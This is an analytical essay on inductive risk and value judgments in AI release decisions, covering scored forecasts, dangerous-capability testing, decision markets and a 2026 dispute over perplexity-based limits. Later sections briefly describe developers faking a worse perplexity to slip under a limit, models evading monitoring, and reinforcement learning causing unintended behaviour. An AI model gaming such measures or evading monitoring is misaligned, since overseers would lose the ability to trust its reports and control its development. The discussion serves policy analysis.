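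Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, defends both Jeffrey's and Levi's replies against their critics but points out that they contradict each other, since Jeffrey says scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses and Levi says they should. Jeffrey's reply is more useful for a deployment decision. A scientist might believe a model will not cause a disaster at either a 0.1% or a 2% risk, but the board's decision may depend on which risk it is.

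### Whether stating a probability is an acceptance

Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 2% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2%. Evidence doesn't prove this hypothesis either, so she must again judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Douglas has objected that this leads to an endless regress, in which the scientist gives a probability that the probability is 2%, then a probability for that, and so on.

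A forecaster can avoid the regress by including her doubts in a single figure. Suppose she is 90% sure that her risk model is sound. The model gives a risk of 0.1%, but she thinks the risk would be 5% if the model were wrong. She should report

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

Her 0.59% is how strongly she believes that the harm will occur, and a proper scoring rule would reward her for reporting exactly that. She hasn't accepted the model or claimed that 0.59% is the one true risk. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains why the adjustment matters. A risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its main argument is correct, and when the disaster is very unlikely, a flaw in the argument can be the larger source of risk.

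Rudner's answer is therefore wrong about what a stated probability means. Henschen also thinks the regress ends quickly in practice, because a real study has a limited number of steps that could go wrong, and researchers can assign probabilities to those errors without accepting anything further.

However, the forecaster still has to decide which possible errors to look for. *Probing the Improbable* considers the worry that nobody can rule out a disaster even from dropping a pencil. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that analysts can always consider more or fewer sources of error, and can state a probability with more or less precision. Each choice has advantages and disadvantages, and no formula determines which is best. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.59% after a week's work might have reported 0.3% or 2%, just as honestly, after a month's.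 Whether the extra three weeks would have been worthwhile depends on what was at stake.

### Choices made before anyone calculates a probability

Douglas shows how judgment can affect the data themselves. In her main example, researchers gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years, and experts examined slides of the rats' livers for cancer. Some slides were ambiguous. Experts evaluated them three times over 12 years and classified some differently. Repeating the study would have cost millions of dollars. If an expert wrongly calls a doubtful slide malignant, the government may regulate industry too strictly, while wrongly calling it benign may expose the public to a dangerous chemical.

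In Henschen's illustrative figures for such a study, 25 of 100 rats exposed to dioxin develop malignant tumours, compared with 15 of 100 unexposed rats. If dioxin had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. A researcher who requires this probability to be below 5% would announce that dioxin causes cancer, but one who requires it to be below 1% would not.

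Jeffrey's scientist avoids that choice by calculating a probability from the data instead of announcing either conclusion. But suppose that 5 of the 25 tumours were borderline and another pathologist would have called them benign. The comparison would then be 20 against 15, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. So any probability calculated from the slides would depend on who classified them.

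The choice of model has a similar effect. Scientists may have to decide whether dioxin is harmless below some dose or whether even tiny doses cause some cancers. The Red Book committee wanted agencies to settle such choices in advance with common guidelines.

Henschen, following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, replies that these early uncertainties contribute to the total uncertainty, which scientists can report. They can do the calculation twice, first counting every borderline slide as malignant and then counting every one as benign. In the example, they would report that dioxin raises the cancer rate by between 5 and 10 percentage points. This works well when there are only a few doubtful choices. With 20 yes/no choices there would be more than a million versions of the analysis, and somebody would have to decide which ones to run.

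Douglas would replace the value-free ideal with a rule that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but never as evidence. A pathologist may take extra care with a doubtful slide because missing a cancer would be serious, but may not call the slide benign to avoid an expensive ban. Scientists may be breaking the rule if new evidence doesn't change their minds.

Even the use of values that Douglas permits can cause trouble when a forecaster advises a board, because the forecaster and the board may both allow for the same danger. Suppose a forecaster believes that the added risk is 0.15% but reports 0.3% to be safe. Baker's 0.2% threshold already reflects how terrible the harm would be. Baker will therefore withhold the model, though even Baker would have released it if the forecaster had reported her actual belief.

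### Hedged statements and coarse categories

Betz suggests that scientists can avoid inductive risk by weakening their claims until each is as certain as "plutonium is toxic". His model is the 2010 guidance for Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report authors, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge. At the highest level, authors give a full probability distribution. With less knowledge, they give a range, an order of magnitude, or only the direction of change. At the lowest level, they explain that the process is poorly understood.

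An adviser on an AI release could say, "We cannot exclude a serious incident, and we know too little to estimate its probability." Douglas argues that anyone who states uncertainty must still judge that the statement is accurate enough. Betz answers that a full admission of ignorance is, for practical purposes, no more doubtful than the facts policymakers already take for granted.

A very safe statement may be useless. An adviser who says the risk is between 0.001% and 20% will almost certainly be right, but a director with a 1% threshold can't tell from that range whether the risk exceeds it. Hicks and colleagues see a tension between being informative and being reliable, and think any balance between the two reflects values.

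Betz's approach is right when the experts know no more than that. But if they have a best guess, leaving it out also influences the decision. A board can limit this problem by asking every forecaster for the same things, such as a best estimate and a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer.

Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) examines a problem that a fixed format can itself create. Steele extends Rudner's first premise from accepting hypotheses to communicating results in the form policymakers need. The IPCC, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A scientist who thinks the probability is between 85% and 93% has to choose between a phrase that may understate her belief and one that may overstate it. Which error is worse depends on how readers will use the report.

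Dethier (2023) notes in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC also rates its "confidence" in findings, and that scientists worry the two scales are not clear enough for their users. Anthropic's analysts face a similar choice between "very low" and "low". Using numbers greatly reduces the problem, though an analyst could still affect the decision by rounding 0.9% to 1%.

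### Whether values do enter forecasts, and whether they must

There is good evidence that interests affect scientific findings. Henschen cites one review in which only 5% of published reports on new drugs were unfavourable when the drug's developer funded the study, compared with 38% when an independent source did. In another review, 90% of government-funded experiments on low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, found significant harm to health, but no industry-funded experiment did. Companies may mainly fund studies of their most promising drugs, which could explain some of the first gap. That explanation fits the second gap less well, because both groups studied the same chemical.

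These findings don't show that values must affect the results. Henschen argues that people who criticise such bias assume the scientists could have avoided it. He also gives an example of scientists who set a standard of evidence without considering anyone's welfare. Before announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, physicists required a signal so strong that chance would produce it only about once in 3.4 million tries. They wanted to allow for the many places they had searched and for errors in their models, and to avoid misdirecting later research.

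Douglas argues that particle physicists can demand so much evidence because little harm results if they are slow to accept a discovery. Their example is a poor guide to AI deployment, where a board may have to decide within weeks and delay does harm.

Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, tests the claim that scientific decisions require values from outside science by imagining a perfect scientist who gives scientific aims a weight of T and all other consequences a weight of 1 − T. If T is 1, she ignores the effects on society but can still set a standard of evidence and reach a decision. Dressel concludes that the argument from inductive risk fails to show that outside values are logically necessary, though he still thinks scientists should sometimes consider them.

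*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes the view that the debate over whether values can have a legitimate role in science "has largely come to a close". But the defences of value-free science by Betz, Henschen and Dressel show that philosophers still disagree about whether values have to enter. The evidence about practice matters more to a board, because its forecasters may own shares in the company and may not ignore that interest, even if a perfect scientist could.

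Some argue that scientists should consider consequences because people rely on what they say. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, an Italian court convicted a group of experts over reassurances given to residents shortly before it struck, though an appeal court later cleared all but one. Schurz advises scientists to state the trade-off and let people choose. If there is a 5% chance of an earthquake, seismologists can tell residents to leave if being at home during one would be at least 20 times as bad as a needless evacuation. Similarly, a forecaster can tell a board, without judging how bad the harm would be, that with an added risk of 0.5%, a release makes sense on expected value only if the benefit is worth more than 0.5% of the harm.

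### Choices inside an AI safety evaluation

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities face the same kinds of choices as the pathologists. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), which uses the search for security flaws in software as its example, warns that a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to very risky decisions. A false alarm can also do harm by keeping a model from people who would benefit from it.

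*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's and Douglas's work to a machine-learning contest, though not one about safety. The contest's models were poor at predicting people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly conclude from this that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss chances to help people, while the opposite mistake may lead governments to waste money on algorithms that harm the people they should help.

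Testers must first decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, such as by giving it better tools, extra training or more attempts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that assessments might not reveal everything a system can do, and that increasingly capable systems might undermine the tests' accuracy. Testers also have to decide which failures count.

Suppose testers give a model 100 attempts at a set of equally difficult hacking tasks. The model succeeds 10 times and fails 70 times, and the testing software crashes during the other 20. The company's capability threshold is a 50% chance of completing a task. The table shows the reported chance under different choices, assuming the attempts are independent.

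| Treatment of crashes | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 10% | 65% |
| Leave them out | 12.5% | 74% |

How the testers treat crashes makes little difference, but the number of attempts they allow determines whether the model crosses the threshold. They could defend allowing either one attempt or several, since a real target might lock out an intruder after one failure, or the attacker might be able to practise on a copy. This is partly a factual question about attackers, which better evidence could answer. Until then, a tester who mainly fears missing a danger will report 65%, and one who mainly fears a false alarm will report 10%. If the testers report all four figures and explain the assumptions behind them, the board can decide which error it would rather risk.

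Testers also have to decide when to stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), evaluators need more time and more direct access than they get, and companies typically have no strong incentive to provide that access. Suppose testers start with a 30% estimate that a model has a dangerous ability, and that if it does, each week of testing has a 40% chance of revealing it. If they find nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls to about 20% after one week, 5% after four weeks and 2% after six.

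All three figures are honest forecasts, and the testers can give any of them without accepting that the model is safe. But a board with a 10% limit on this probability would withhold the model after one week and release it after four. Another week of testing is worthwhile or not depending on how bad a delay would be compared with missing a danger, so the board or a regulator should decide whether to continue. If the testers stop because the launch date has arrived, the company has already made that decision by setting the date.

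### From "no evidence of uplift" to "low risk"

Evaluators use "uplift" for the amount by which AI increases someone's ability to cause harm. A writer could truthfully report that Active Site's laboratory trial found no evidence of uplift on the core tasks, which novices with AI completed no more often than novices without it. But the trial does not establish that uplift was small. If the two groups were about the same size, a standard 95% confidence interval would include an increase of up to about 6 percentage points, which would nearly double the 6.6% success rate without AI.

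"Low risk" is a much stronger claim than "no evidence of uplift." To make it, someone must forecast how many people would try to misuse the model and how much damage they could do, and then make a value judgment about how much risk counts as low. A tester who goes straight from "no evidence of uplift" to "low risk" has made those forecasts and that judgment without stating them.

Levi's scientist would suspend judgment after an inconclusive trial, but the board can't, because the company will either release the model or not. If a test is inconclusive, the decision therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares two views. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests whose results would unambiguously persuade them and the public. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative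 evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries often must.

Righetti also holds that a model that can't pass a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, whereas a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The second claim is sound, because a model that scores well may not be of real help to a beginner. The first depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to pass, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful ability.

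Better tests would produce fewer inconclusive results, but they wouldn't settle who should bear the burden of proof when a result is inconclusive. That depends on whether releasing a dangerous model is worse than withholding a safe one. The people who set the decision rule should answer this question before testing begins. Otherwise, the testers will answer it by how they word inconclusive results.

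### Scored forecasts and market prices

Much of Rudner's argument doesn't apply to scoring rules and markets. A forecaster who reports 0.59% doesn't have to accept any hypothesis, and neither does a trader who buys a contract at 2 cents because she thinks it is worth 3. A forecaster who exaggerates a risk because the harm would be terrible always worsens her expected score, though the penalty can be tiny for rare harms, as earlier sections showed.

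But the size of the payment affects how hard forecasters look for errors. Whoever sets the payment, or the subsidy for a market, therefore decides how much a better forecast is worth, which depends on how bad the harm would be.

Someone also has to define the event being forecast. If a contract on serious incidents counts only deaths, its price can be accurate without reflecting the risk of fraud that ruins thousands of people. Dressel grants that a probability can depend on which outcomes people consider worth protecting, but argues that forecasters need no further value judgments once the definition is fixed. The board can therefore make this value judgment itself by writing the definition when it chooses its goal.

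Even when an event is carefully defined, somebody must rule on whether it happened. An ordinary event contract pays everything or nothing, so Rudner's first premise applies again, because the judge has to accept or reject a hypothesis, often on incomplete evidence. This is trivial for a share price, but for Abaluck's question about whether access to GPT-7 was a substantial cause of an epidemic, the judge might have only a damaged laptop and some deleted chats as evidence.

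The judge's standard of proof affects the price. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 3% chance of causing a serious incident within a year. A strict judge would blame the model in half of the cases where it had caused an incident and in 0.2% of the cases where it had not. For a lenient judge, the figures would be 90% and 1%. Since traders are paid according to the ruling, the price would be about 1.7% with the strict judge (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.002) and 3.7% with the lenient one. A board with a 2% threshold would release the model in the first case and withhold it in the second, even though everyone agrees on the risk.

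Publishing the standard of proof in advance would at least let the board know what the price means. Naming the judges early and barring them from trading would make it harder for anyone to choose a standard that suits their bets.

The exchange could also apply Jeffrey's solution to the ruling. A panel would state the probability that the model caused an incident, and the contract would pay that fraction of a dollar. If the panel were 40% sure, each contract would pay 40 cents. With a well-calibrated panel, the average payment would match the real risk, so the price would be 3 cents, and nobody would have to choose a standard of proof. But calibration is hard to check when the true cause of most incidents is never established, and a panel that tended to blame AI too often would raise the price just as a lenient judge would.

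## Whether the goal can be fixed before the forecast

Forecasters can leave value judgments to a board only if the board first decides which outcomes count, how much each is worth and when to measure them. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy, Hanson's plan to vote on goals and bet on policies, because he doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily.

An AI release can illustrate what Cowen may have meant by his brief remark. Suppose a board includes employment in the score it uses to judge the results of a release. Forecasters then report that the model would eliminate 50,000 jobs, but that a compensation scheme would replace the workers' full income. Some directors counted jobs only because they believed that losing one makes people poor, and they no longer want to count these losses. Others still do, because they think work matters in itself. All the directors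 voted for the same goal, but some did so because of a belief about what unemployment does to people.

### Hanson's answers

Hanson doesn't claim that anyone can write a perfect measure at the start. In a reply to the statistician Andrew Gelman's *Questions about Futarchy*, he says he suggested GDP only as a starting point, and that elected representatives' entire job would be to improve the measure. He would also revise the other rules step by step, starting with conservative ones and letting traders approve looser ones later.

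Gelman had asked why the measure should not be survey-reported happiness. But he noted that people who oppose the government may call themselves unhappy to make it look bad, and Hanson agreed. In a survey on whether a new AI model had improved people's lives, the developer's fans and critics would also be tempted to answer dishonestly. GDP is harder to manipulate in this way, but it leaves out much of what people care about.

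Gelman also suggests that formal decision rules suit institutions whose members agree on their goals and need to justify decisions carefully. A company choosing between two coding tools may fit that description, but a country deciding whether to accept a risk of catastrophe in return for faster medical research does not. Its representatives would have to bargain over the weights in the measure, much as they now bargain over policies. Hanson's answer shows how people could correct a measure, but not how they would agree on one.

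### Goals that resist measurement

Suppose a company could release a model that imitates anyone's voice. The release would be worth $100 million to customers, who would use the model to copy the voices of 2 million people without permission. If the board values the harm at $20 a person, the total harm is $40 million and the release goes ahead. But some of those people object to being copied at all, and paying them afterwards is not the same as having their consent. The total would also be $40 million if the whole loss fell on 400 people who each lost $100,000.

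The best reply is that a board doesn't have to put everything into one sum. It can make consent a condition of release and ask forecasters how many people's voices customers would copy without consent. It can also multiply any loss above $10,000 by three, which would raise the cost of harming the 400 people to $120 million and block the release. Forecasters can estimate all the quantities, but the board must still choose the multiplier. It must also decide how many violations are too many, since no company can promise that nobody will misuse a voice.

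One of Gelman's readers proposed that voters rank their goals and that officials derive the weights from the rankings. A ranking contains too little information to determine the weights. Two directors may both rank safety above access, even though one would delay a useful model by a year to prevent a single serious injury and the other would delay it by only a week. Goals can also overlap, so a score that includes both security incidents and money lost to hackers counts many of the same harms twice.

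### Effects that arrive after contracts pay

A tutoring model might raise students' marks in its first year but leave them worse at writing without help ten years later. Contracts that pay after one year would reward traders for predicting the marks and ignoring any later effect on students' writing.

Contracts that paid out after ten years would cover the later harm, but traders have little reason to correct the prices of such long-term contracts unless they expect to sell early. They might expect to sell early with the tutoring model, since each year's exams would provide new evidence, but not with a harm that gave no early warning.

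The directors also have to decide how much a distant harm matters. If they discount the future by 3% a year, a loss of $1 billion in 50 years counts as $228 million today. At 1%, it counts as $608 million. Traders can forecast the loss, but the board can't learn from their forecasts how much weight to give people who will be alive in 50 years.

### Preferences that change once the facts are known

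Suppose a board gives little weight to emotional dependence when it defines the score for a companion chatbot. Forecasters then report that most of the heavy users would be lonely 13-year-olds, and the directors want to give dependence more weight. This looks like learning, because the forecast made them picture an outcome they had weighed only in the abstract. But a board that expected large profits could use the same freedom to change the weights to play down a harm after learning it was likely.

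As a safeguard, Hanson proposes a second market that forecasts welfare as people will define it after a delay. This market doesn't distinguish between directors who revise the measure because they have learned something and directors who have merely found an excuse, because traders would be paid for predicting the revised measure in both cases.

A board could instead adopt a one-way rule, under which any revision that made a release harder would apply at once and any that made it easier would wait until the next model. This would prevent convenient changes of mind but delay some good ones. In the employment example, directors who learned that the workers would keep their income could not act on that until the next model.

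### Measures that become targets

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a release score counts reported security incidents. The company can prevent ten incidents for $1 million, or it can spend $100,000 on a long reporting form that leaves twenty incidents unreported and so improves the score twice as much.

A decision market would not correct this, since traders are paid according to the published score.

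Outside auditors could count the incidents instead, or the board could choose a measure that is harder to fake. Death records are hard to falsify but miss most of the harm a model might do, while a survey of users' wellbeing covers more but is easier to distort. Defenders of explicit measures can also reply that a company without one still has revenue as a target, which leaves out even more. That is a good argument against deciding by revenue, but a weaker one against leaving the decision to experienced people who would notice what the form was for.

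### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that could become a target for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models predict text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

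(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called pretraining loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss on its own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

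Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that tests of particular skills soon become too easy, but perplexity has remained a useful measure for years. Under his proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explains the values behind it, that AI should maximise human empowerment and that people should keep control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes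 (2026), in a commentary on OpenAI's post with the same title, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. One objection is that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3.

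Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse, with almost no effort, without weakening the model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to train a model to give 7.7% of its probability to a meaningless token that never occurs. This would raise a loss from 0.68 to 0.76, and the developer could block that token whenever anyone used the model. An auditor with access to the model would probably catch this, but might miss subtler changes to the training.

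His remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

### Which parts of the dispute are factual

The two companies disagree less about the facts than the exchange suggests. Pachocki concedes that training models to reason greatly improves their abilities without lowering perplexity, and that figures from different companies are not directly comparable. Caputo had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that companies' shift to other methods threatened to undermine rules aimed at the scale of pretraining.

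OpenAI's history illustrates the problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although almost three years separate them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress between the two models. Perplexity has improved quickly since GPT-5.2, so a limit would restrict more now. One critic worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

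How much a limit would slow progress is an open factual question. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with published weights. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, because companies would probably put more effort into the methods it did not restrict. Ivanov stresses that the result may not apply to private models.

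The table separates the factual questions from the value judgments.

| Question | Type | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much can models improve at a fixed perplexity? | Fact | Scores for the leading companies' models |
| Can developers fake a worse perplexity without detection? | Fact | Trials in which one team tries to cheat and another tries to catch it |
| Does more reinforcement learning cause more misbehaviour? | Fact | Experiments that vary the amount |
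| Is half the current pace slow enough? | Value | A public decision about the benefits and dangers of speed |
| Is it worse to stop a harmless model or to miss a dangerous one? | Value | A decision about how much each mistake matters |
| What should the limit prevent? | Value | Agreement on the purpose before anyone chooses a measure |

The last question gets the least attention. Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and say society must decide how far it should go. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds stronger AI, without human oversight. These aims overlap, since Pachocki also expects AI could soon speed up AI research. But if a model were far better at medicine than any doctor and nobody used it for AI research, it might break Altman and Brockman's limit without threatening Kaplan's aim.

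Kaplan's preferred measures fit his purpose. Besides loss, he would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The disagreement about what to measure is therefore partly about what the limit is for, and better data on perplexity would not settle that.

### Added risk and total risk

OpenAI's limits would compare AI with people, and would loosen as human abilities grew. Limits on risk need a baseline too. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a company's model would raise the chance of a catastrophe in the next year from 2% to 2.1%. Of the existing 2%, AI models already in use account for 1.5 percentage points and other causes for 0.5.

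| What the limit covers | Question for the forecasters | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk added by this release | How much higher is the risk than if the company withholds the model and others carry on? | 0.1 points | Pass |
| Risk from all AI models | How much higher is the risk than if no developer had released one? | 1.6 points | Fail |
| Total risk | What is the risk after the release? | 2.1% | Fail |

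Forecasters could agree on every number here and still not know whether the model passes, because somebody has to choose the baseline first. That choice depends on how responsible a company should be for dangers that others have created.

Supporters of the added-risk test argue that it measures what the company can change. If the company withholds the model, everyone still faces a 2% risk. The total-risk test would also reject a security tool that reduced the risk from 2% to 1.8%, because 1.8% is still above the limit.

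Supporters of the total-risk test reply that the people in danger face the whole 2.1%, and that a test of added risk lets risk build up across companies. A single developer could also split a dangerous 1-percentage-point increase into ten small steps.

A developer's added risk can be zero when other developers create the same danger. Suppose three companies each plan to release a model that would make a certain attack possible. The risk of that attack is 2% if any of them releases its model and zero if none does. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds no risk, because the other two would release theirs anyway. All three therefore pass a test based on added risk, even though together they create the entire 2%. Critics compare this to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, where one laboratory's carelessness would not excuse another's.

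The better test depends on who is deciding. A company that controls only its own model needs to know how much risk the model adds, or it may withhold a model that would make people safer. A regulator that can restrict every developer should also look at the total risk, because it can change the 2%. To stop companies from dividing a large risk into small steps, it could fix the baseline on one date and add up every increase since then. Ten releases that each added 0.1 percentage points would then use up the 1% allowance.

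### Three remedies and their costs

A board could report several measures side by side, since a developer would find it harder to fake all of them than one. Both companies accept this approach to some extent, because Pachocki's limits would use other measurements as well as perplexity. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of AI development done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

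Using several measures can produce conflicting results. Suppose there are four, each of which wrongly flags 10% of safe models and correctly flags 70% of dangerous ones, independently of the others. A board that stops a release after any one flag will stop 34% of safe models, while a board that requires all four flags will catch only 24% of dangerous ones. Without a rule for combining the measures, a company can point to whichever result looks best.

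Another remedy is to let an elected or public body veto a release that scores well. The body could object that the voice model violates people's rights, even if the score left those rights out. One of Gelman's readers suggested the reverse, with a market acting as a house of the legislature. The market would veto bills that traders expected to harm the country, and legislators could resubmit a bill without the offending section. For an AI model, a regulator might approve a full release, the market might block it, and the company might then propose a staged one.

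A public veto removes much of the discipline of stating the goal in advance. Officials who can refuse for any reason never have to say what would satisfy them, and they may respond to political pressure more than to the forecast. They also can't use a veto to approve a good release that was wrongly rejected because of its score. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and propose a matching change to the next score would restore some of the discipline.

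The people who set the goal and those who make the forecasts could also take turns. The directors would publish a provisional score, and the forecasters would report the likely results, including important ones that the score left out. The directors would then revise the score, and the forecasters would report again. In the employment example, the directors would discover in the first round that they disagreed about why jobs mattered, and they could settle this before deciding on the release. OpenAI and Anthropic completed something like one round in 12 days, when Pachocki proposed a measure and Kaplan replied with evidence of what it missed and a list of additions.

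This remedy takes time, and it weakens the protection against convenient changes of mind. Forecasters may also learn which number would change the directors' decision and adjust their next forecast accordingly. A board could limit these problems by fixing the number of rounds, publishing every version of the score and getting the last forecast from people who took no part in earlier rounds. The directors would have to commit to the final score before seeing that forecast, and keep to it even if they disliked the result.
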